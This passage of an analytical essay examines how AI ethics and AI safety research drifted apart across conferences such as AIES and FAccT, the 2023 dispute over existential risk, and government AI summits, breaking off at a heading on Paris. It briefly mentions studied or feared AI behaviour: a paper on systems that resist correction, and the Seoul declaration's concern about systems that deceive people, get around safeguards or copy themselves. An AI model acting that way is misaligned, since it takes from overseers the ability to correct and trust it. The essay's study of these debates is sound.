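Computer scientists treat a paper at a selective conference as a finished publication, and papers at large general conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML count most toward a job in machine learning. CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their conference papers, has counted NeurIPS and ICML but not AIES or FAccT. Departments of law, philosophy and sociology mostly judge people on journal articles and books. Their researchers can find readers from other fields at AIES or FAccT, and would get little extra credit for a paper at NeurIPS.

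A hypothetical example shows how strongly publishing incentives can sort researchers by venue. Suppose a hiring committee gives a safety researcher three points for a paper at a machine-learning conference and one point for a paper at AIES. If the paper has a 25% chance of acceptance at the machine-learning conference and a 32% chance at AIES, submitting it would earn an average of 0.75 points at the former and 0.32 at the latter. A sociologist with an interview study might get one point at either venue and have the same 32% chance at AIES, but only a 2% chance at the machine-learning conference. Submitting the study would then earn an average of 0.32 points at AIES and 0.02 at the machine-learning conference.

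Neither researcher dislikes the other's community. Even if the machine-learning paper earned only 1.5 points, it would be worth 0.375 on average, so every safety researcher facing these odds would make the same choice. A small difference in rewards could therefore lead one community to leave a mixed conference, even if nobody minded being outnumbered.

Reviewers' standards affect a paper's odds of acceptance. Machine-learning reviewers usually look for an experiment, a benchmark result or a proof, and may not know how to judge an argument about legal liability. Reviewers at an ethics conference are more likely to ask whom a system affects. For 2026, AIES especially encouraged work "grounded in real-world AI deployments and institutional settings". A paper on how to supervise a system that doesn't exist yet can hardly meet that description, although the organisers didn't require papers to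 do so.

The organisers also influence these standards when they recruit reviewers. In *AIES 2026 invites PC members!*, a message on the Association of Internet Researchers' mailing list, they sought people who wanted to "shape the field". Many internet researchers are social scientists. But the organisers may have advertised to safety researchers too, so one message is weak evidence about the balance of reviewers.

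Speed also favours preprints and forum posts over conferences. Authors had to submit papers for AIES 2026 by 21 May, eight weeks before the decisions and nearly five months before the conference. A preprint can be online within days, as can a post on LessWrong, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh name as an outlet for new safety work. The forum is popular with people who worry about existential risk, so a post there quickly reaches those most likely to build on it. A safety laboratory may also take such a post seriously when hiring, though a university committee probably would not.

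But speed alone can't explain the separation, because AIES accepts papers already posted as preprints. Researchers who post a preprint and don't submit it there must think that the extra publication isn't worth the work, or that their paper belongs somewhere else.

### What FAccT's members say

The best evidence of how researchers experience these pressures comes from FAccT. Laufer and colleagues emailed 918 of its authors, reviewers and organisers from 2018 to 2021, and 60 answered. On average, they rated FAccT 3.95 out of 5 for exposing its members to ideas from other disciplines, but 3.11 for how the reviewers' mixed backgrounds had affected the quality of peer review.

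Several respondents wanted separate tracks with specialist reviewers, but one objected that this would create silos. A forum shared by ethics and safety researchers has the same trade-off. Specialists would probably judge a safety paper more competently, but sending every paper to specialists would make the conference more like two smaller ones.

Some respondents thought being associated with FAccT could be risky for junior researchers. Others feared the conference drew people who cared about values away from mainstream computer science. Respondents also gave fairly low ratings to FAccT's work in philosophy, history and culture. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be because philosophers have better venues. People who tested the questionnaire made a similar point about privacy research. These comments fit the incentive explanation, but they concern fields within or close to AI ethics,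 and the survey had no question about safety researchers.

Culture could also keep people away from FAccT. One survey respondent reported hearing people speak with "true disdain towards engineers". Another complained that FAccT scholarship had become all criticism. Most safety research is technical, so a safety researcher who met this attitude would have a reason to avoid FAccT unrelated to career rewards. The survey's response rate was 6.5%, so it can't show how common the attitude was.

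Safety was not a prominent subject in FAccT's early years. Laufer and colleagues sorted 224 papers by topic, allowing more than one topic per paper, and found that 69% dealt with fairness, 26% with transparency, 26% with accountability and 17% with "long-term impact". That last label can be misleading, because the most common subject under it was trust and disinformation. However, safety was among the 19 values that respondents proposed adding to FAccT's scope, so at least one of them saw it as a gap.

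Four years later, members hardly raised the subject. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) describes an attempt to let members set the agenda for changing the conference. At the 2025 conference, six participants in three pairs wrote 33 statements by completing sentences such as "FAccT should…". The researchers put these on Polis, a website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and can add their own but can't reply to each other. By August, 128 people had cast about 4,500 votes, and 59 usable statements remained.

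Dudy and colleagues sorted the statements into 11 themes. The most common were the conference's format, inclusivity and geographic diversity, and none of the 11 was the relationship with AI safety. More than three-quarters of those who voted on the statement agreed that FAccT should be open and welcoming. Members agreed less on how to achieve such ideals, though several practical proposals had majority support:

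| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run local meetups for people who can't get visas | 71% | 0% | 29% |
| Offer more ways to meet people, such as poster sessions | 68% | 4% | 27% |
| Charge different prices in different countries | 68% | 14% | 19% |

Opinion was divided on industry's role and on whether FAccT should aim for practical effects beyond the conference.

A majority also agreed that FAccT must remain a top venue for research on computing and social justice. Members evidently care about the conference's standing, as we would expect if incentives shaped where researchers publish. Because they connect that standing with social justice, a safety researcher could reasonably conclude that a paper on controlling advanced systems would do better elsewhere.

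The voters may not be typical. They amount to about 6.5% of the members of FAccT's main Slack channel, and only nine of them returned to vote on newer statements, so the early statements received the most votes. People who had already left for other conferences were unlikely to see the invitation.

### Presenting the same work twice

Conferences can make it easier to reach a second community by letting authors present work that they publish elsewhere. In 2018, AAAI/ACM let authors with accepted AIES papers print only a one-page abstract in the proceedings, with a link to the full text. This option was meant to protect scholars whose journals refuse results already published in conference proceedings.

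FAccT similarly let authors publish an extended abstract and remain free to publish the full work elsewhere. This option seems to have met a need, since 38 (17%) of the 224 papers that Laufer and colleagues collected were such abstracts.

The 2018 rule also helped computer scientists. An author could submit a result already published at another conference to AIES, as long as only the abstract appeared in the AIES proceedings. A safety researcher could therefore get credit for a paper at a machine-learning conference and then present the same work to lawyers and philosophers.

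By 2025, AIES no longer took papers that an archival conference or journal had already accepted, though it kept the one-page abstract for authors who planned to publish in a journal later. The 2026 rule is the same. A philosopher can therefore still present at AIES first and publish in a journal afterwards, but a safety researcher whose paper has been accepted at NeurIPS can no longer bring it to AIES. Such rules are normal at academic conferences, and the organisers may simply have wanted new work.

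AIES also stopped meeting alongside a major AI conference. The first AIES took place in New Orleans just before the general conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, so researchers could attend both on one trip. By 2025 AIES was a separate event in Madrid. Machine-learning researchers now had to find the time and money for another trip, though the change made no difference to ethicists who would never have gone to the larger conference.

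### What did AIES ask for?

The topics in the calls for papers are one measure of the agenda. In the table, a topic counts as safety if it mentions value alignment, human-level AI, or the control, safety or oversight of AI systems. Repeated topics count once.

| Call | Topics | Safety topics | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 | Value alignment; human-level AI; controlling AI | 25% |
| 2025 | 16 | Governance, control, safety and security; value alignment and moral decisions | 13% |
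| 2026 | 29 | The two from 2025; control, alignment and scalable oversight; ethics and safety in agents and robots | 14% |

Safety's share of the topics roughly halved between 2018 and 2025, although the number of safety topics fell only from three to two. A call can add a safety topic without moving toward safety overall. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *2nd Annual Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and Society* (2018), the organisers of the 2019 call added "safety and security" to the concerns in their opening paragraph, but they also added accountability, transparency and privacy, so the balance moved slightly toward ethics.

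The 2026 call is the most explicit about technical safety since the first. It includes "scalable oversight", a safety researcher's term for supervising systems whose work is too complex or extensive for people to check directly. The term wasn't in the 2018 or 2025 list. The organisers also added a group of topics on critique, including "resistance, and refusal", so they seem to have widened the conference to include more of both technical safety and critique. Human-level AI, the 2018 topic closest to existential risk, has not returned.

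### What did AIES put on stage?

The public events have changed more than the research. AIES's *Panels* shows that the first conference, in 2018, opened with a discussion of "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence", and AI Matters reported a full auditorium. The two panels in 2025 were about competing approaches to AI governance and how to teach AI ethics. But although the 2018 discussion had the safety community's subject in its title, few people from that community were on stage. The speakers came from Oxford, Harvard, Yale and the University of Texas, and none represented a safety organisation.

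The five invited talks in 2018 covered a survey of moral choices for self-driving cars, the future of jobs, civil liberties, the limits of value alignment, and empathy. None was mainly about catastrophic risk. In the talk on value alignment, the philosopher Patrick Lin argued that good values would not settle the many decisions that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

According to AIES's *The Program Guide* (2025), Miriam Fernandez spoke that year about technology and violence against women, and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem about the future of AI ethics. Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, warned that ethics could disappear from debates on responsible AI as people talked less about ethics and harm and more about safety and risk. She was describing the wider field, since ethics was still clearly a larger subject than safety at AIES.

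Ethics researchers don't appear to have taken over the conference either, judging by who chairs it. None of the 2025 or 2026 chairs lists a post at a centre for existential risk like the one Huw Price held in 2018, but several had been involved from the beginning. Nicholas Mattei ran the student programme in 2018 and co-chaired the whole programme in 2025. Virginia Dignum, a general co-chair for 2026, was on the first programme committee.

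### What did AIES accept?

Accepted papers are a better test than calls for papers, which only invite work. For a rough count, a paper can be classed as safety if its title mentions aligning AI with human values or preferences, controlling or correcting AI, AI safety, attacks on a model's safeguards, or misbehaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Papers on bias, privacy and general risk don't count.

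By this rule, safety's share of the programme barely changed between 2018 and 2025. In 2018, two of the 32 talks in the paper sessions (6%) were about safety. One was Ryan Carey's paper on systems that resist correction, and the other discussed value alignment and the rights of service robots. In 2025, three of the 40 talks before the closing session on risk management (7.5%) were about safety. Including posters, about 18 of the 238 papers accepted that year (8%) were.

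These figures depend heavily on how talks are classified. The 2018 programme also had a talk on regulating AI accidents and one on the risks of an AI race. Counting these as safety talks would double the 2018 share to 12.5% but leave the 2025 count at three, so the share would fall modestly instead of staying flat. A paper's main subject can also be unclear from its title. A proper count would have two people independently classify each paper by its abstract.

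Ten of the 18 safety papers at AIES in 2025 are about the values, preferences or expectations a system should follow, including one on the problems of combining many people's values and one on aligning AI with public values. Only a few deal with more technical questions, such as whether AI agents drift from the goals they were given. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the same concentration on values in papers that bridge the two fields. AIES appears to attract safety research that already needs philosophers and social scientists, while engineers working on control have less reason to come.

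The 2025 organisers gave this shared ground its own session, "Alignment with Whom?", which included two papers on value alignment, one on testing guardrails, and one arguing against using language models to interpret the law. This mixture is closer to the original aim of AIES than one would expect from the overall count.

### Where did the growth go?

The rival explanation is that safety research grew faster elsewhere and AIES itself changed little. The accepted papers support this. AIES grew too, but much later and more slowly:

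| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162 | 61 | 38% |
| 2019 | 220 | 70 | 32% |
| 2020 | 211 | 71 | 34% |
| 2021 | 278 | 106 | 38% |
| 2022 | 235 | 79 | 34% |
| 2023 | 237 | 68 | 29% |
| 2024 | 468 | 150 | 32% |
| 2025 | 748 | 238 | 32% |

AIES accepted three and a half times as many papers in 2025 as in 2023. Over the same two years, the number of safety papers at the ten conferences in Silva's study rose eightfold, from 160 to 1,282. Safety's share of AIES papers could therefore have stayed the same, or risen a little, and still fallen far behind its share of the research pool.

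Tougher selection probably didn't cause the drift at AIES. The conference's acceptance rate in 2025 was the same as in 2019 and higher than in 2023, although the 2025 general chairs called that year's selection the most competitive to date. But AIES doesn't publish acceptance rates by topic, so reviewers could still have rejected safety papers more often than others.

There were also enough safety papers to balance AIES. Safety papers made up about half of the two fields' combined total in 2025. To match that share, AIES would have needed roughly 120 safety papers instead of 18, assuming that each of its papers belongs to one field or the other. The extra hundred or so would equal only about 8% of the safety papers in Silva's count for that year, so AIES could have been balanced even if most safety researchers had kept publishing where they did.

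So the rival explanation describes what happened at AIES but doesn't explain why so few of the new safety papers went there. Publishing incentives may be the reason. Many of the new safety researchers may also have trained in machine learning and sent their papers to the conferences they already knew, without comparing the rewards. These two explanations are hard to separate because people usually learn which venues matter from the supervisors and colleagues who later judge their work.

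### Does safety have a conference of its own?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh claim that no peer-reviewed conference deals exclusively with AI safety. Their collection of safety papers excludes blog posts, so it probably understates how much safety research happens outside formal publishing.

SaTML, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, comes closest to being a conference exclusively for AI safety. It began in 2023 and publishes peer-reviewed papers, and much of its work on attacks against models would count as safety under a broad definition. But it also covers privacy and fairness, and it grew out of computer security more than worries about losing control of AI. IASEAI's conference is designed to cover both ethics and safety. Safety therefore has no conference of its own if "exclusively" is taken strictly, but by that standard ethics hardly has one either, since AIES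 and FAccT both publish some safety work.

Safety researchers may not need a separate conference when general AI conferences welcome their work. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which helped found AIES, added a special track on AI alignment to its main conference in 2025. Researchers can now have alignment work reviewed by specialists there and get credit for publishing at a large AI conference. This probably helps the field, but it also gives safety researchers one less reason to submit to AIES.

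The AIES rule on previously published work can be used to test how much incentives matter. If career credit was the main obstacle, safety researchers should have used the 2018 rule to present work at AIES that they had already published at machine-learning conferences, and should have done so less after the rule changed. If they rarely used the rule, credit was probably not what kept them away, and restoring it would do little to bring them back.

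## Did the 2023 dispute over existential risk divide the forums?

The dispute probably did not divide the academic conferences, at least. In 2023, AI ethics and AI safety researchers argued in public about whether talk of human extinction distracts from present harms. But people from both communities signed FAccT's statement that June, and AIES had begun to change years earlier. Experiments have since found no consistent sign that news about existential risk makes people worry less about present harms. It is less clear whether concern about existential risk takes money or policymakers' time from work on those harms.

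### Four statements in three months

The dispute began with an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. Early signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the institute now counts 31,810 signatures. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the institute then started to verify new signatories.

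FLI supported its warning with research from both communities. It cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 FAccT paper on large language models, and a 2022 AIES paper on how current AI might add to existential risk. On 31 March, the four researchers who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected in a reply published through Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They accused FLI of fearmongering and hype about imaginary "powerful digital minds", and asked for regulation of the companies already building and selling AI. Mitchell told reporters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Three days later, Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) pointed readers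 to the reply and called for rights-based laws.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its single sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it proposed no policy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did several people with a history at AIES, including Stuart Russell, Gillian Hadfield and Anca Dragan. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that governments and companies should confront this risk while also dealing with immediate ones such as misinformation.

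FAccT's executive committee and other signatories responded with a statement in June, during the FAccT conference in Chicago. They welcomed the growing calls to protect the public from AI. They said their research had long anticipated harms from systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", and urged policymakers to make full use of existing tools for designing, auditing and resisting AI. They didn't mention extinction or criticise anyone who had. More than 150 people had signed when VentureBeat published *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, and the conference now gives the total as over 250.

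The signatures are the best evidence against a clean split. Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane, all known for work on present harms, signed the statement. So did Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the safety researchers David Krueger, Andrew Critch and Roman Yampolskiy. Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed both this statement and the one on extinction. But the text was broadly worded, so it was easy to sign, and signatories didn't have to agree on which harms to prioritize.

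### What the letter and the reply had in common

The pause letter and the reply overlapped more than their tone suggests.

| Measure | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Labels or watermarks for AI-generated media | Yes | Yes |
| Responsibility of AI companies for harm | Yes | Yes |
| A pause in training the most powerful models | Yes | No |
| Public money for technical safety research | Yes | No |
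| Compulsory disclosure of training data and model design | No | Yes |
| A say for the people AI affects most | No | Yes |

Both groups also said unelected technology leaders shouldn't decide the future of AI. Gebru and her co-authors added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money shouldn't either, and wanted to hear from migrants under digital surveillance, workers who filter disturbing material, artists and gig workers.

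The four researchers who replied to the FLI letter went too far in claiming that it addressed none of the ongoing harms. Its signatories had asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and the reply endorsed their proposal to label synthetic media. But the researchers were right that the letter left out exploited workers and the use of other people's data. The remaining disagreement was largely about whom to blame, since the researchers blamed the makers of AI systems, while FLI warned about systems that their own makers could not control.

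### The distraction argument

The distraction argument is the claim that attention to existential risk takes attention and resources from present harms. It has four premises:

1. Attention and money for dealing with AI's harms are limited.
2. Existential risk takes a large share of them.
3. Present harms get less as a result.
4. Present harms deserve priority.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* points out that people and institutions have finite attention, which hardly anyone disputes. Safety researchers reply that the amount available for AI isn't fixed. Häggström argues that alarm about one danger may draw attention to AI as a whole, and some of that attention may go to the other dangers.

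A forum can drift toward safety without holding any less ethics research than before. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends ten hours a year on AI, eight on present harms and two on existential risk. Alarm then leads it to give existential risk half the time. If the committee still has only ten hours, present harms lose three. If it now spends 20 hours on AI, present harms gain two hours, although their share falls from 80% to 50%. In that case, ethics researchers could correctly say that their share had shrunk, and safety researchers could correctly reply that nobody had taken any time from them.

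The evidence on the second premise is mixed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critique of one argument for existential risk, cites a British summit, more than $600 million for FLI, a safety organisation, and a California bill on catastrophic risk as signs of the political weight of existential risk. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that California's governor vetoed that bill and signed others on deepfakes, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. FLI's funding supports the distraction argument only if its donors would otherwise have paid for work on present harms.

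Critics have suggested several ways that talk of extinction might draw attention away from present harms. It might make AI seem more powerful and attract investment, give technology executives the leading role in policy debates, help companies steer discussion toward the future, or lead politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for any of these. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives were already powerful, and companies in dangerous industries such as tobacco have usually played down risks instead of exaggerating them.

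One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for FLI, so they aren't neutral. They concede that some trade-offs are possible, since removing bias from training data might do little to prevent extinction. Present harms could also lose attention in a simpler way than any of the four they examine, which leaves a gap in their case. A minister with one free hour for AI might spend it all on extinction risk, whatever executives or investors were doing.

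The fourth premise depends on how likely extinction is. Ethics researchers say that present harms are certain and fall on people with little power. After a *Nature* editorial made a similar case, the philosopher Huw Price, one of the first chairs of AIES, replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. As his title suggests, a large enough disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and someone who calls it a "ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker did, will set different priorities whatever researchers learn about attention.

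Ranking present harms against long-term risks matters less when one policy addresses both. An essay in TIME gives the example of independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might also catch systems that evade human control. An essay in Noema similarly argues that work on present problems would also reduce long-term risks.

### Does news about extinction crowd out other worries?

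The best test of the third premise concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would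 be.

The existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as statistically significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
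|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the six changes is statistically significant, and it is an increase. The only hint of distraction is a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in May 2024, which narrowly misses significance and didn't reappear in June. The plausible range for the June change is roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as May's looks unlikely among Americans. But half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so there could still be a distraction effect in Britain.

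Häggström cites a smaller experiment with a similar result. People who thought about AI safety first gave more support to policies against AI bias, though only 82 people took part.

### Grants, policymakers' time and conference slots

Survey respondents can become more worried about every danger at once, but a foundation with a fixed budget can't give more to one cause without giving less to another. Five headlines are also a much weaker influence than months of lobbying or a year of news coverage. The experiments are evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, concludes that they don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

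The limited evidence on grants doesn't show that AI ethics groups lost funding. In August 2023, after both the pause letter and the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the League had been $570,000 over five years, about a quarter as much per year. Gebru's institute also received more per year than before. But Ford already supported work on present harms, and may have given more because it feared that others would neglect them. Grants from funders with no prior commitment to either community, such as national research councils, would be a better test.

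Policymakers' time is harder to measure. In October 2023, a coalition including Human Rights Watch urged Congress to focus on AI's current effects, so civil-society organisations evidently thought these might be neglected. A House of Lords committee partly agreed. It had heard the warnings about extinction but gave priority to other risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee found the fears of extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract from nearer problems.

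Neglect of social harms can have other causes. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied all 18 reports by AI committees in American states and found that they often left out the broader social concerns that researchers emphasise. This omission would support the distraction argument if the reports with the most material on catastrophe had the least on social harms. Otherwise, the committees may just have been more interested in economic growth.

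AIES has grown quickly since 2023, which left room for more ethics and safety papers. Across Silva's ten conferences, there were also far more ethics papers in 2025 than in 2020, even though their share had fallen and safety papers had overtaken them. Conference slots are still the closest thing to a fixed resource, because a programme has room for only so many talks and each additional safety talk displaces another, so ethics research might have grown faster without the competition.

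### Dismissal by association

Safety researchers, in turn, complain that critics reject their concerns because of who funds the researchers or what else they believe. In their reply to FLI, Gebru and her co-authors called longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future matter enormously, a "dangerous ideology". They linked FLI to hopes of colonising space and creating trillions of digital people. Journalists pointed out that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI. It gave about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer.

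Häggström objects most strongly to the label TESCREAL, an acronym Émile Torres invented for seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres connected these movements to eugenics and racism. Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton as saying that superhuman AI is a more serious threat than bias, but cutting the end of his sentence, where he said that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

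Asking about money and ideology is reasonable when the issue is who sets the agenda, but it can't settle whether AI might escape human control. Häggström concedes that his opponents have a point about some people, since the heads of the leading laboratories signed the extinction statement and kept racing to build more powerful systems. In the same essay, he does some of what he complains about by suggesting, in what he calls speculation, that many ethics researchers dismiss existential risk because of their attachment to identity politics.

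He had expected each side to be telling the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. This is a safety researcher's reading of the literature. Even if it is accurate, safety researchers had less reason to make such demands because their subject was already in the headlines.

### Did anyone stop coming?

The tone on social media was often hostile, and Bender and Gebru both attacked the pause letter on Twitter. But an angry post doesn't show that anyone left a forum. Better evidence would be a speaker refusing an invitation, an organiser resigning, or someone cancelling a joint event because of the dispute. Häggström doesn't describe any such case, though he had good reason to mention one. People often decline invitations privately, so his silence is only weak evidence that there were no such cases.

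Häggström does describe opponents who kept meeting. In June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark of FLI debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell before an audience in Toronto. That October, Häggström debated Virginia Dignum, now a general co-chair of AIES. In December, Janet Haven, the director of Data & Society, spoke at a US Senate forum on "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" (Haven, 2023, *Written Statement of Janet Haven*). Data & Society had backed the reply to FLI eight months earlier.

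FAccT also still published work close to AI safety. Its 2023 proceedings include *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, in which Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) examine systems that act with growing independence. They probably submitted it before the pause letter, so it shows how open FAccT was when the dispute began, but not later. To test whether the dispute gradually drove safety researchers away, one could check whether those who signed FAccT's statement published less there after 2023 than before, compared with FAccT's other authors.

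The hostility predated the 2023 dispute. In November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other". Experts quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried in 2022 that stories about superintelligence might distract people from pressing issues. The new emphasis in AIES's call for papers and Access Now's resignation from the Partnership on AI also came before 2023.

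AIES shows no obvious break after 2023 either. Safety's share of the programme was about as small in 2025 as in 2018, though it may have dipped in between.

The dispute may have had a slower effect on trust. Bristow and colleagues argue that the idea of two opposing camps still affects how much people working on AI can trust each other and collaborate. They recommend that researchers say publicly when they agree with the other side, because people who privately hold mixed views may otherwise think they are alone. They presented this argument at AIES in 2024, so by then the dispute was itself a topic at a mixed forum.

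## Why did the government summits move toward safety and then away from it?

The government summits changed direction mainly because each host chose the subject, the guests and the text. Britain focused the first one, in November 2023, on the dangers of the most powerful AI systems. Later hosts wanted investment and wider access to AI, and safety researchers lost most of their place on the agenda. Ethics researchers gained little from the change. By 2025 people in both communities were calling the summits a missed opportunity, and the British and American governments were changing the remits of their new AI safety institutes.

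### What Britain put on the agenda

British officials moved the Bletchley Park summit toward safety before it began by choosing "frontier AI" as its subject, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones available. In the UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), they singled out the dangers of misuse (such as help with a biological or cyber attack) and loss of control. They also acknowledged misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, but left these to national governments and existing international bodies such as the Council of Europe.

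Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, defended this choice by saying that no global discussion had dealt in depth with frontier AI alone. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* objects that well-funded organisations, often with ties to technology companies, were already working on frontier and catastrophic risks. Both could be right, because Donelan seems to have meant discussions between governments, while AlgorithmWatch meant research and advocacy groups.

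The guest list was more mixed than the agenda. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 academic and civil-society bodies on a companion page to the introduction. By a rough count, seven worked mainly on AI safety, including the Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center, and five worked mainly on present harms, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the others were universities, think tanks and learned societies.

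These guests spent the first day at eight roundtables, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises. Three were about misuse, sudden leaps in capability, and loss of control, respectively. Participants in the loss-of-control discussion agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but thought there was too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. They also raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development. Only one roundtable was mainly about harm to society. Its participants applied the safety community's word "existential" to present harms, calling the social risks of frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

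Participants disagreed about which risks should come first, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), agreed by 28 countries and the European Union, called fairness, privacy and bias mitigation "critically important", but its joint agenda covered only frontier risk. The main practical results also addressed safety researchers' concerns about frontier AI more than ethics researchers' concerns. Governments and companies agreed on state-led testing of new models before release, and Britain commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI from Yoshua Bengio.

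### The letter to the prime minister

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that the summit was a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, organised the letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) names Amnesty International, Access Now and several international union confederations among the signatories.

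They called the summit a "closed door event" and complained that it concentrated on remote risks from systems built by the companies that now wanted to shape the rules. As examples of present harms, they cited people being fired by an algorithm, profiled for a loan by postcode, or subjected to discredited predictive policing. They argued that dealing with these harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones, and they wanted the communities most exposed to AI to have an equal say.

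The complaint was strongest on workers, because the official list of attendees includes no trade union. It was weaker on civil society in general, because AI Now and Mozilla signed the letter but are both on the list. The letter described civil society's involvement as "selective and limited", which is more accurate than the Open Rights Group's statement that the government had excluded critical expert and activist voices.

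Officials had planned for about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused, but about 150 came. The 27 foreign governments and some 40 companies and industry bodies left little room for anyone else. The letter's organisers spoke at their own event in London, the AI and Society Forum, the day before the summit opened.

### Seoul added goals and cut the guest list

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in May 2024. Its title no longer included "Safety", though the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* describes safety as the focus of the discussions. The Korea Times (2024) reported that innovation and inclusion were new goals. The ministers' statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has six numbered paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity.

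The safety paragraphs were more specific than anything from Bletchley. Ministers described systems that might deceive people, get around safeguards or copy themselves without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Separately, 16 organisations promised not to develop highly advanced AI if they couldn't mitigate the risk of people losing control of it.

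The official lists show a large change in who took part:

| Organisations listed | Bletchley | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Academic and civil-society bodies | 46 | 9 |
| Of these, mainly AI safety | 7 | 2 |
| Of these, mainly present harms | 5 | 2 |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 |

The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists two safety groups, Concordia AI and FLI, and two groups concerned with present harms, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Humane Intelligence, which organises public tests of AI systems. Industry's share of the organisations rose from 47% to 67%. The shares of ethics and safety groups both fell, but the balance between them hardly changed. These are counts of organisations, not people, and a few organisations are hard to classify, so the fall in the number of outside groups is much firmer evidence than the exact shares.

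### Both communities leave Paris unhappy

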